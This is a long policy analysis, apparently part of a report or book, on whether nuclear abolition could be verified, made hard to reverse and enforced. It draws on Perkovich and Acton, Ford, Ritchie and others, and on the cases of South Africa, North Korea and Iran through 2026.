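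Governments would face strong pressure at home to keep the laboratories. Perkovich and Acton expect the laboratories and their political patrons to lobby for a large, well-equipped staff, whatever the strategic merits. Opposition parties could accuse a government of leaving the country defenseless, and ministers might insist on a reserve just to avoid the accusation. Perkovich and Acton link South Africa's decision to dismantle its bombs in secret to this kind of pressure. Zaluar writes that weapons establishments have been very ingenious in devising arguments against abolition, and blames them for blocking a test ban since the 1950s.

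Before New START was ratified in 2010, Republican senators demanded more money for the weapons complex as a condition of considering the treaty, which made fairly modest cuts. The Obama administration planned to spend more than $85 billion on the complex over ten years. Senators would probably demand more for a treaty that left no warheads than they obtained for one that left 1,550 deployed on each side.

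Perkovich and Acton proposed that laboratory staff model which capabilities for rebuilding nuclear weapons would make their own country feel safe, and which of those capabilities other countries could tolerate. They noted that most American research had considered only the first question.

### One laboratory too many

Suppose two former rivals, A and B, agree to go to zero. Both dismantle their weapons and accept inspection. B closes its weapons laboratory, and its designers retire or move to universities. A keeps its laboratory fully staffed and says it needs the experts to help verify disarmament and to guard against cheating by others. B's government has to decide how to interpret this.

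B can infer very little about whether A plans to break out from A's decision to keep its laboratory. Suppose B had put the chance of a secret plan at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. A government with such a plan would almost certainly keep its laboratory, say with a probability of 95 percent. A government without a plan would probably keep it too, out of caution or because of domestic politics, say with a probability of 80 percent. B should therefore multiply its odds by 95/80, which raises the chance of a plan from 5 percent to about 6. If A had closed the laboratory, the chance would have fallen to just over 1 percent. These probabilities are invented, but similar ones would lead to the same conclusion. Because so few governments would close a laboratory, closing one is good evidence of peaceful intentions, while keeping one is only weak evidence of bad intentions.

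B would learn more from what the laboratory does. Ford suggests that a state in a hurry might design warheads for quick assembly and store finished components. Suppose inspectors found such a store, and that 60 percent of governments with a secret plan would build one but only 5 percent of the others. B's estimate would rise from 6 percent to about 43. The store could still have an innocent explanation. In the mid-1990s the United States built up extra stocks of neutron generators, a non-nuclear part of its warheads, to cover the gap while it closed one factory and opened another. A could avoid much suspicion by announcing such stockpiling in advance.

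B can draw a firmer conclusion about time. The IAEA's conversion times assume a well-prepared state, and a working laboratory would keep A nearly that well prepared. B, whose experts have scattered, would be much less prepared. If both had the same plutonium in the same form, A might need weeks and B many months. B has to take this difference seriously even if it trusts A's present leaders completely, because a later government would inherit the laboratory.

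B could respond by reopening its own laboratory, but A would then have to wonder what B was planning. B would do better to bargain over A's fissile material, since A's laboratory would worry B much less if A had diluted its uranium to reactor fuel and sent its plutonium abroad. A would then have to obtain fissile material again before its designers could make much progress toward a weapon, and inspectors are more likely to detect that than theoretical weapons work.

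## Whether disarmament can be made hard to reverse

A state that has diluted its uranium and closed its weapons laboratory can still decide to rearm. Diplomats use the word "irreversibility" for whatever makes rearming difficult. In 2000 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to apply "the principle of irreversibility" to nuclear disarmament, but they have never agreed on what it means.

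Most specialists treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. Disarmament is harder to reverse the longer a state would need to rebuild its weapons, the more this would cost, and the more likely other governments are to notice. Suppose two states each dismantle all 200 of their warheads. One stores the cores next to the factory that made them. The other dilutes its uranium into reactor fuel, ships its plutonium abroad and demolishes the factory. The first might rearm in weeks, while the second would need years and would have to build a new factory, which satellites could photograph.

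Strictly speaking, irreversibility is "simply a fiction", as Ford argued in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* (2024). A country that has built nuclear weapons from scratch can do it again, and more easily now that everyone knows it is possible. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so Ford thinks demanding irreversibility is confusing at best.

Few specialists dispute Ford's premise. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, accepts it and compares irreversibility to Kant's regulative ideal, a standard that people can approach but never reach. A hospital can sensibly aim for no infections even if it never gets there. This part of Ford's objection would lose most of its force if treaties required disarmament to be slow, expensive and conspicuous to undo.

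His other objection is that reversibility can be useful. Ford argues, plausibly, that without the reserve of warheads it kept after the Cold War, the United States would have cut its deployed forces more slowly and might have stopped much sooner. He also fears that the United States let its weapons factories shrink so far that Russia and China feel encouraged to build up, knowing that the Americans would struggle to keep pace. He offers no evidence from Moscow or Beijing for this, and both governments have other reasons to want more weapons.

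### Nine steps and the time to undo them

In *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025) agree with Ford that no technical measure can rule out rearmament. They seek confidence through a combination of measures. States would dismantle the weapons and then the industry that makes them, continue inspections long afterwards, and try to keep international relations calm enough that no state wants to rearm.

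One study divides disarmament into nine steps and rates how much each adds to irreversibility. For most steps, it also estimates how long the step would delay a state that wanted to rearm, with rearming generally defined as making ten or more weapons.

| Step | Effect | Delay to rearmament | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take warheads off missiles and aircraft, and disable these | Limited | Small, but a large reversal would be visible | The same missiles and aircraft carry conventional weapons |
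| Monitor stored warheads and cores | Limited | Small | Storage sites are highly secret |
| Destroy the cores | Moderate | Months to a year if the core factory survives, otherwise years | Inspectors must not learn weapon designs |
| Stop making cores | Moderate | Months or years | Secret production |
| Destroy the core factories | Significant | Several years | Small secret workshops |
| Dispose of fissile material | Significant | At least two to five years | Plutonium is slow and costly to dispose of |
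| Destroy military enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and plutonium reactors | Significant | About five years, less with civilian plants | Agreeing on what counts as destroyed |
| Stop funding weapons laboratories | Significant | No estimate | Research spending is hard to monitor |
| Destroy all enrichment and reprocessing plants, civilian ones included | Significant | Five to ten years, perhaps longer | Countries that depend on nuclear power would resist |

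Mayhew and colleagues do not rank the steps by feasibility, but their comments suggest a rough order. They think nuclear-armed states could account for their warheads early on, using methods that reveal little. Destroying the cores is feasible if information barriers protect the designs, and it makes later inspection easier because most of the secrets disappear with the cores. Diluting uranium has already proved affordable. They doubt that negotiations would produce a ban on all enrichment and reprocessing, and they expect nuclear-armed states to reject outright any demand to convert or scrap their missiles and aircraft.

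The delays in the table cannot be added together, because a government that had lost both its core factory and its fissile material could start replacing them at the same time. Its total delay would be closer to the longer of the two than to their sum. Destroying the cores delays rearmament by only months if the factory that made them is still running, and closing the factory adds little delay if the cores are still in storage. Together, the steps would do more to make rearming expensive and likely to be detected than to make it slower.

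The estimates are expert judgments by Bernstein, who spent his career at American national laboratories. The ranges are wide because they depend heavily on what a state has left and how much risk to its workers it would accept.

How a state disarms also affects how much others believe it. When France closed its nuclear test center in the Pacific, it declared the step irreversible and invited an IAEA mission to visit. North Korea invited only foreign journalists to watch it destroy its Punggye-ri test site in 2018 and never called the step irreversible. Other governments now suspect it of rebuilding the site.

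Inspections have to continue after the weapons are dismantled. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles provided for inspections until ten years after the last missile was gone. The parties then stopped inspecting, partly to save money. When the United States later accused Russia of cheating, there were no inspectors to settle the dispute, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

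Mayhew and colleagues also surveyed officials from 14 states without nuclear weapons and three of the five recognized nuclear powers. The states without weapons split evenly on whether to restrict enrichment and reprocessing to help make disarmament irreversible. One official from a nuclear power said that a change of national policy could reverse any of the measures for securing old weapon material.

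### A weapons complex left alone

Neglect would cause some of the delay in rearming, even without demolition. Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, describes a weapons complex as a system of materials, plants, skilled people, institutions, and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. The system lasts only as long as people keep recruiting staff, repairing equipment, paying suppliers and winning over politicians. He borrows a distinction between weak decline, in which production has stopped but a government could still put the parts back together, and strong decline, in which the equipment is gone and the people who knew how to use it have died or forgotten.

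The name for this process comes from Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who dreaded it. In 1991 he told Congress that the decay of the American weapons complex amounted to "self-imposed structural disarmament". Ritchie uses the phrase to describe the American experience of the 1990s, which he treats as an illustration of how a weapons complex could deteriorate.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, senior officials in Washington lost interest in nuclear weapons, and officers stopped seeing nuclear work as a route to promotion. The Pentagon abolished the post of the defense secretary's principal adviser on them. The laboratories lost so many experts that Congress ordered several inquiries. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, managers shut down the processing of uranium parts in 1994 because of safety violations and did not restart it until the late 1990s.

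The biggest loss was at Rocky Flats, which had made more than a thousand plutonium cores a year during the Cold War. It stopped in 1989, and its closure forced the United States to end production of its newest submarine warhead while the government still planned to build thousands of new weapons. Officials estimated in the 1990s that moving the work elsewhere would take at least 12 years.

That was optimistic. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons complex, now plans to make 80 cores a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, said this was probably NNSA's largest investment ever in weapons production and found that NNSA had no complete schedule or cost estimate for it.

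Congress had required the agency to make at least 10 usable cores in fiscal 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether it had met the requirement, a spokesman declined to answer, citing classification. The agency probably had not. According to Salem (2026), in *EnergySec*, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that Los Alamos had "just begun" production. He aimed for 100 cores during the present administration and 80 a year by 2030.

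It is hard to believe that the second goal will be met. GAO estimates that the Savannah River plant will not be ready until September 2035 and will cost more than $22 billion, according to the Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*. To meet the goal without it, Los Alamos would have to make more than two and a half times as many cores as planned, and it has had trouble even buying the sealed glove boxes in which technicians handle plutonium. NNSA still has no integrated schedule for plutonium work, which GAO first asked for in 2020, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026). GAO's latest review covered 12 major projects that did not yet have a set budget and schedule. Eight were on hold, had design problems or changes, or were still working out what such problems would cost.

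The planned opening of Savannah River comes 46 years after work ended at Rocky Flats, but a disarmed state would probably need less time. The United States was in no hurry for much of that period because it still had thousands of cores, and it is building under peacetime safety rules and budgets. Mayhew and colleagues think that a state with a working factory and little concern for safety could make 10 to 100 cores in months. The American record is good evidence that a large arsenal would be slow to rebuild, but much weaker evidence of how soon a frightened government could make its first ten weapons.

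Ritchie's other example is nuclear testing, which the United States stopped but tried, mostly without success, to stay ready to resume. A 1993 presidential directive required the weapons complex to be able to test within two to three years of an order. The laboratories kept staff at the Nevada test site, ran exercises and maintained a list of retired specialists to call on. But a 2021 study at Johns Hopkins University concluded that the country would struggle to meet its deadlines, because the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John Hopkins, a retired Los Alamos director of testing, wrote that the whole process would "have to be reinvented, not simply resumed".

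Officials claimed in 2017 that they could carry out a simple test in six to ten months if they waived some rules. A government in a crisis would probably want a simple test, so the longer estimates may not apply.

Ritchie is skeptical of plans for a disarmed state to keep the means to rebuild its arsenal quickly, because he expects the political will to pay for them to fade. If he is right, neighbors would have less to fear from such a virtual arsenal, but its owner could not rely on it as a deterrent. The decay would also be uneven, and Russia, which continually remanufactures its warheads, might keep its skills longer than the United States.

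### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The skills that disappeared from the test site are partly what sociologists call tacit knowledge, which people have not put into words and perhaps cannot. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* contrasts it with explicit knowledge, which people can record in a document or computer file. Someone can learn the theory of welding from a manual, but usually has to stand next to a welder to learn how to do it well.

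MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that designing a nuclear weapon depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in "an important (though qualified) sense". A state that wanted them again would have written sources but would have to work out much for itself.

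They based this on the history of how the weapons developed and spread, and on the recollections of designers. In a summary for The Independent, they wrote that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. That experience is better evidence than the designers' own accounts of how much their work depends on experience, since people who have spent their lives on a craft seldom think they would be easy to replace.

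Events since 1995 give the argument some support. The anthropologist Gusterson (2005), who studied the American weapons laboratories, found that even replacing the epoxy in an aging weapon could alarm design teams, who could no longer test whether the weapon still worked. He also described how the laboratories were trying to train a new generation through simulation. The training matters because a physicist who was 30 at the last American test, in 1992, is now 64.

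There is also evidence on the other side. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory ran a secret project, the "Nth Country Experiment", to find out whether a small country could design a bomb from published sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts that the laboratory chose three young physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons, and that they produced a design. They did not have to build the bomb, though, and much of the tacit knowledge concerns how to build one.

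The Manhattan Project probably sets a rough upper limit on how long the loss of bomb-making expertise could delay a rich and determined state. Its staff started in 1942 with no experience of making bombs and finished in 1945. That was an all-out wartime effort, but they could not be sure that a bomb would work, and a state rebuilding its arsenal after abolition would know that it could.

The loss of skills would make some weapons much harder to rebuild than others. Ritchie expects a simple fission bomb, carried by an aircraft, to be much easier to recreate than a small thermonuclear warhead for a long-range missile. A former great power might be able to make a crude bomb within a few years, long before it recovered anything like its old arsenal.

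### South Africa

South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It dismantled its six bombs, then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and disclosed the program in 1993.

The government then gave the IAEA more access than any state had before. According to Mayhew and colleagues, inspectors verified that South Africa had destroyed all non-nuclear parts made specifically for the weapons and had decommissioned the program's facilities. It had also destroyed the program's software and either destroyed the specialized equipment or converted it to peaceful use.

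Destroying evidence of this kind makes rearmament harder, but it also gives inspectors less to check. South Africa reduced this problem by keeping operating records that helped inspectors reconstruct how much uranium it had produced. In 1995, four years after South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect, the IAEA reported "no indications to suggest that the initial inventory is incomplete". This finding does not prove that the inventory was complete, and the IAEA never formally declares such a question settled for any country.

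South Africa kept its highly enriched uranium, although it placed all of it under safeguards. It took most of the steps in the Vienna Center's table that concern factories and equipment but did not dispose of the material. To rearm, it would have needed mainly to remake the parts and the tools.

It also still had its weapons experts. The government struggled to find them work, and 16 of them threatened to sell what they knew. They later admitted they had been bluffing to get a better retirement package.

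Despite all this, few governments worry about South African rearmament, mostly for political reasons. Ford points out that South Africa disarmed as apartheid was ending and the Communist threat that had preoccupied the white government was disappearing. Argentina and Brazil likewise replaced their military rulers before they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants. Ford concludes that a campaign for irreversible disarmament should begin with the rivalries that make governments want the weapons.

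South Africa's white minority government dismantled its nuclear weapons before it gave up power. The government elected in 1994 inherited the uranium and many of the experts, and its only commitments about the old arsenal were those its predecessor had signed. Neither it nor any later government has tried to rebuild the weapons.

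## Who would enforce a ban against a state that breaks out

Nobody forced South Africa to disarm or has had to stop it from rearming. If another state did start to rebuild its arsenal, other governments would have to agree that it had broken the ban and then find a way to make it stop. Plans for abolition have mostly neglected this problem. The Australian government set up the Canberra Commission in 1995 to draw up a realistic program for reaching zero. The commission's report was 120 pages long, but according to Perkovich and Acton in *Enforcement*, the fourth chapter of their paper, it said only that the Security Council should keep considering how to enforce the ban.

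Enforcing a ban on nuclear weapons requires both punishments and the authority to impose them. The punishments have to be severe enough to deter a government from cheating, or to deny it what it hoped to gain. Someone also has to be able to order them in time, by a procedure that other states accept as legitimate. Most earlier writers on disarmament worked on the punishments and assumed that someone would order them.

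Enforcers would use familiar measures, starting with a demand that the state explain and end the violation. They could then cut off nuclear cooperation, stop selling arms, gradually impose economic sanctions and, as some analysts propose, expel the state from every international organization. As a last resort they could bomb the weapons plants or remove the government. A government thinking of cheating will consider how likely each punishment is as well as how severe, so a certain trade embargo may deter it more than an unlikely invasion.

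### Why most breaches would be disputed

Perkovich and Acton think the dramatic case, in which a leader attacks another state and announces that he has secretly built a bomb, is among the less likely ones. It is more probable that a medium-sized power would build a few weapons to keep a larger one from intervening on its territory. Most probable of all are activities whose purpose is unclear. Adapting a list by Bruce Larkin, who wrote an encyclopedia of nuclear disarmament, and adding one item of their own, they expect governments to disagree about six things:

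- whether the state is breaking out, or ever meant to;
- whether what it did is serious enough to call for enforcement;
- how urgent the matter is, since estimates of breakout time differ;
- whether the available means of enforcement would work;
- how much enforcement matters compared with their other interests in the accused state;
- whether a proposed measure is unsound and mainly a way for the enforcers to gain power.

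Suppose inspectors found that a state had secretly made polonium-210, which can help start a weapon's chain reaction, but saw no sign that it was acquiring fissile material. Polonium also has civilian uses. Iran made some around 1990 and said it was for research on long-lived batteries. The state's friends could argue that nobody can build a bomb without fissile material, while its enemies could answer that a careful cheater would prepare everything else first.

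Inspectors might also find a secret enrichment plant that had never enriched anything. Natanz, in Iran, was such a plant when outsiders exposed it in 2002. Iran claimed it had broken no rule, because its arrangements with the IAEA at the time required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. The agency later established that Iran had committed other breaches, such as failing to report uranium it had imported and used in experiments.

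Better inspection would not remove these disputes, and Perkovich and Acton call early detection "a mixed blessing". It gives other governments more time to respond but less evidence of what the activity was for. A state caught early could claim a clerical mistake, or even admit that it had begun work on a weapon but say it only wanted to frighten a threatening neighbor and get the world's attention.

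Some states would also have more at stake than others. Israel is so small that a few warheads could destroy it. Britain would hardly survive as a functioning state if it lost London, and it lacks the conventional forces to be confident of stopping a distant enemy. The United States could probably absorb such an attack and destroy the attacker without nuclear weapons, although Perkovich and Acton doubt that any American government would view the loss of a city so calmly.

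Alliances would also affect how governments respond. If inspectors caught Israel making centrifuges during a crisis with Egypt, Washington would probably want a gentler response than Moscow or Paris. If they had questions about Japan, China would probably be the one to want a stern response. Governments also have aims that compete with nonproliferation. In 2004 President Bush called the spread of nuclear weapons the greatest threat to his country, but the next year he agreed to nuclear cooperation with India, which had built its arsenal outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

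### The Security Council and India's price

Perkovich and Acton find it hard to imagine any enforcer other than the Security Council, because its five permanent members would all have to consent to a replacement. Each of the five could then still veto action against itself or its friends.

If each of the five permanent members had a 90 percent chance of supporting action in a given case, and each decided independently, all five would support it only 59 percent of the time. Real votes are not independent, and the more serious difficulty is that support depends on which state has broken out. It might be close to certain against a state with no friends, but no permanent member would vote to punish itself.

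Schell and the Chinese general Pan Zhenqiang complained that the Adelphi paper paid too little attention to a great power as the violator. Perkovich and Acton accept the criticism in *What's Next?*, their reply to the critics. Great powers might have the least reason to cheat, since they would have strong conventional forces, but Perkovich and Acton note that Russia was found not to have eliminated all its biological weapons, though a treaty required it to. They also recall that the Council and the major powers did practically nothing when Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, although Iraq was not even a great power.

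One remedy would be to abolish the Security Council veto, at least for nuclear violations. Ernesto Zedillo, the former Mexican president, thought abolition would reach "a dead end" without veto reform, and he saw no reason why a larger Council would work better under the same voting rules. Perkovich and Acton agree that the veto is an obstacle, but they think at least one of the five permanent members is more likely to insist on keeping it than all five are to give it up along with their weapons. Even if the Council could order enforcement by majority vote, smaller states would still hesitate to cut off trade with the United States or China, which could retaliate.

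India would make reform of the Security Council harder. It has long wanted a permanent seat and could make one a condition of giving up its nuclear weapons. Perkovich and Acton expect that if the Council were to enforce the ban, India would demand a veto as well as a seat, because no Indian party could easily accept an arrangement in which China could block enforcement and India could not. Pakistan would probably oppose this, ask for the same treatment or rally other states against it. If each veto holder independently had a 90 percent chance of agreeing to enforcement, a sixth veto would lower the chance of agreement from 59 to 53 percent. Israel would not ask for a seat, but before giving up its weapons it would want to see the Council enforce resolutions that affected its own security.

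V. R. Raghavan, the Indian contributor to the debate, thought India was unlikely to join "a coalition of enforcers" and wanted enforcement to be subject to the will of all the UN's members. Perkovich and Acton asked how such a body could act reliably and on time, and how India expected anybody to enforce the disarmament it advocated.

### Other ways to give the order

The abolition treaty could set up a separate body without vetoes, which would avoid the quarrel over Council seats and let the five permanent members keep their vetoes on everything else. But a nuclear accusation would usually be tied up with other disputes. If the accused state were also at war with a neighbor, the new body might order sanctions while the Council was arranging a ceasefire that depended on lifting them, and someone would have to decide which order prevailed. Mian suggested letting the International Court of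 Justice judge disputes over compliance. The court might be good at weighing the polonium evidence, but its cases usually take years, and it cannot enforce its judgments.

Automatic sanctions would remove the need to persuade governments to act after a violation. Once inspectors had established a violation according to agreed criteria, every state would have to freeze investment in the violator, stop selling it arms and perhaps end other trade. Perkovich and Acton doubt that governments would agree to this. Governments want to judge each case before they risk a confrontation, and domestic opponents would warn that a false accusation could bring sanctions on their own country. Even if sanctions were automatic, investors in a powerful violator would still fear retaliation. Patricia Lewis, a physicist and former head of the UN's disarmament research institute, agreed, writing in *Verification,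 Compliance, and Enforcement* that a fixed scale of reprisals "just would not work".

Six years later governments adopted something close to it. The Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed any participant in the deal to report a serious breach. The UN sanctions that the deal had lifted would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so an ally of the accused state could not use its veto to stop the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the clause on August 28, 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions off received four of fifteen votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

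The Iran deal's snapback clause worked as a procedure, restoring UN sanctions much faster than a new resolution could have. Russia and China had accepted the clause in advance, which Perkovich and Acton would hardly have predicted, but when it was used they declared the result legally void and refused to recognize the sanctions. In 2020 the United States, which had left the deal two years earlier, had also tried to invoke the clause, and nearly all the other Council members said it had lost the right. The clause was only partly automatic, because governments decided when to use it, and it applied to one country that was not a great power. It is a promising model for enforcement against states like Iran, but it offers little hope against Russia.

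If no authorized body acted, some states could act without authorization. Perkovich and Acton assume that the most powerful states would keep this option whatever the treaty said, and that other governments would worry about it when deciding whether to join. Coalitions can move quickly, but they can also be wrong, as in 2003, when an American-led coalition invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq no longer had. Lewis recalls that inspectors' findings often contradicted what governments believed, and that governments preferred their secret intelligence. A coalition is an option only against a state much weaker than its members.

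A more exotic proposal would give the enforcers nuclear weapons. In 1994 the American analyst Roger Speed published a plan for an international nuclear force. The nuclear-armed states would first keep small arsenals but let the Security Council decide on their use, by majority vote and subject to the veto. Later they would hand over their remaining weapons to a force that reported to the Council. The force's only task would be to deter, and possibly retaliate against, a state that had hidden or built a bomb. Speed thought the permanent members would give up their vetoes for that purpose.

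The plan is compatible with nuclear zero in the strict sense, since no state would own a weapon. But each country that gave up an arsenal, including India, Pakistan and Israel, would probably want an equal say in the force. Some states without weapons would fear that an international body might use the weapons, while others would fear that it never would, in which case they would deter nobody. Perkovich and Acton's main objection is that governments willing to hand over their arsenals and their vetoes would trust one another enough to have little need for the force.

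### Leaving the treaty

A state that wanted the bomb might not have to violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. A state could acquire enrichment plants for peaceful purposes, withdraw, and then use them for weapons. It could also withdraw after inspectors had caught it cheating. Perkovich and Acton call both "dishonourable withdrawal".

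An abolition treaty could omit a withdrawal clause, as the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons, does. The argument for this is stronger at zero than today, because five recognized nuclear powers can now counterbalance a state that leaves, and at zero there would be no nuclear powers to do so. But all recent arms-control agreements have had a withdrawal clause, and governments would probably insist on one unless they were sure the Council would protect them.

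Perkovich and Acton prefer to keep the right to withdraw but limit it. The treaty could list the circumstances that justify leaving, require long consultations, and forbid withdrawal by any state that had already broken the rules. Robert Einhorn, a former American assistant secretary of state, proposed that a departing state submit to inspections as intrusive as those in Iraq in late 2002, to show that it had not already started a weapons program. Under a version of an idea from Pierre Goldschmidt, formerly head of safeguards at the IAEA, suppliers would sell nuclear equipment only to states that gave up the right to withdraw or agreed that safeguards on the equipment would continue after withdrawal.

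Under the 2017 prohibition treaty, a party must give twelve months' notice before withdrawing, and if it is in an armed conflict when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the conflict is over. This delays withdrawal when a government would most want to leave, but the treaty does not stop a state from leaving after a violation.

These rules would make it harder to claim that a departing state had done nothing wrong, which would prevent some of the disagreements Perkovich and Acton list, though none of the rules would physically stop a state from leaving. Einhorn's inspections would also help, because other governments would learn a good deal about what the state was hiding if it refused them.

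### A concert of great powers

Every one of these schemes would fail if the great powers were deeply at odds, so Harald Müller would start with their relations. *The Importance of Framework Conditions* takes as its model the Concert of Europe, the system of conferences and consultation that kept peace among the great powers after the Napoleonic Wars. Under the seven principles Müller lists, the members treat one another as equals, give up strategies based on military superiority, respect one another's vital interests, consult permanently, renounce the unilateral use of force, consult more intensively as soon as a crisis looms, and seek no one-sided advantage in it. For modern use, he adds that they must respect the integrity of smaller states that obey international law, because those states would otherwise have a reason to want the bomb.

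These habits would produce unity against a rule-breaker, which might extend to joint military action. Without them, Müller warned, great powers would look for allies against each other, and a state developing the bomb could be an ideal "bridgehead" against a rival.

Müller thought Security Council reform would take too long, so he wanted to build the concert of powers by adding at least China and India to the G8, the group of seven rich democracies and Russia. The seven suspended Russia in 2014 after it seized Crimea, and the G8 ceased to exist. The original Concert of Europe lasted about four decades, until the Crimean War, but a nuclear ban would need to be enforced indefinitely.

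Schell was more hopeful. He thought states were halfhearted about enforcing what was then a double standard, and that if every nuclear power staked its own security on abolition, together they would generate "raw power" against any holdout. Perkovich and Acton make the related point that disarmament makes ordinary members of the treaty more willing to help enforce it. This is plausible for countries such as Brazil and Egypt, which resent the present inequality, but less so for Russia and China, whose reluctance to punish their friends has more to do with rivalry than with fairness.

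Lewis wanted consistent enforcement and called it perhaps the greatest challenge in nuclear disarmament. Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria had all received different treatment, and states without weapons could not tell what the rules were. She also disputed that strong enforcement could make up for gaps in verification. She argued that, except in Iraq in 1991, inspectors had done their job better than enforcers had done theirs.

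Events in Libya have since made consistency harder to believe in. The country gave up its nuclear weapons program in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons.

Perkovich and Acton proposed judging whether the Security Council could enforce a ban by whether its permanent members cooperated against proliferation in the meantime. Without that cooperation, they wrote, negotiations on abolition would stop. North Korea and Iran have been the test cases.

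### North Korea

In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. When they asked to examine two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board reported the country to the Security Council on April 1, and the Council asked it to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

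The United States came close to using force against North Korea in 1994. William Perry, then defense secretary, who later co-wrote the 2007 article, had a plan prepared for striking the reactor site at Yongbyon, but he feared that a strike would start a war in which North Korea could shell Seoul. The United States negotiated instead, and North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

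The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced on January 10, 2003 that it would be out of the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The IAEA reported the matter to the Council again in February, and the Council discussed it in April but adopted nothing.

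North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on October 9, 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later, thirteen and a half years after the IAEA's first report. The governments with the most influence had other priorities. China did not want its neighbor to collapse, and the Bush administration wavered between wanting a deal and wanting a different government in Pyongyang.

The Security Council tightened sanctions on North Korea as the danger grew. By the end of 2017 it had banned the country's main exports and capped its oil imports, with Russia and China voting in favor. But in May 2022 Russia and China vetoed new sanctions over missile tests. In March 2024 Russia vetoed extending the mandate of the experts who monitored the existing sanctions, and in June it signed a defense pact with North Korea, which later sent troops to fight Ukraine. Müller's warning about bridgeheads fits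 this case fairly well.

No country ever attacked North Korea's nuclear plants. That avoided a war that could have killed very large numbers of Koreans, but North Korea now has an estimated 60 warheads. The eight-year freeze, which rested on a bargain, is the only measure that clearly stopped plutonium production for long.

### Iran

Iran's case moved faster, though 52 months still passed between the exposure of Natanz and the first sanctions. The delay was not all wasted, because Iran suspended enrichment for much of it under agreements with Britain, France and Germany, who hoped to avoid a confrontation. When the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, 27 of its 35 members voted in favor, including Russia and China, and the sanctions resolution that December was unanimous.

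Sanctions alone did not stop Iran's nuclear program. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges running at the end of 2006 and had installed about 19,000 by 2013. Sanctions may have helped to produce the 2015 deal, which removed roughly two-thirds of the centrifuges and brought closer inspection. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied, and Iran then began to exceed the deal's limits.

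On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined later, both without authorization from the UN Security Council. They decided and acted in less time than a breakout would have taken, which no international body had ever done. They also acted before anyone had shown that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

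The bombing wrecked three enrichment plants but, by American estimates, set Iran's nuclear program back less than a year because it did not remove the uranium. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That is nearly half of Iran's stock before the attacks and enough for about five weapons if enriched further.

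The war that began on February 28, 2026 went much further. American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit missile sites, airfields and air defenses. Nuclear sites also came under attack. The fighting led to a ceasefire in April and a memorandum of understanding in June, but the memorandum soon fell apart over the Strait of Hormuz (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). Iran has closed the strait to ships that do not accept its terms, and the American navy is blockading Iranian ports.

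The costs have been heavy on both sides. In his opinion column *Trump's 'no war, no peace' strategy on Iran has run its course*, Al-Sharif (2026) put the cost to the United States at $48.3 billion, not counting repairs to bases, and cited an International Monetary Fund forecast that Iran's economy would shrink by 7.6 percent in 2026. He sees little sign that the blockade has changed Iran's terms. Oil prices were more than 30 percent higher in early December than before the war, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

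On September 9, in the middle of the war, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) gave the vote as 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, and this time Russia and China voted against. The charge still concerned the uranium traces, which Western officials suspect could come from a weapons program that ended in 2003. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could block any sanctions. In October, Grossi, the head of the IAEA, asked Iran at a Council meeting to let inspectors in immediately, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

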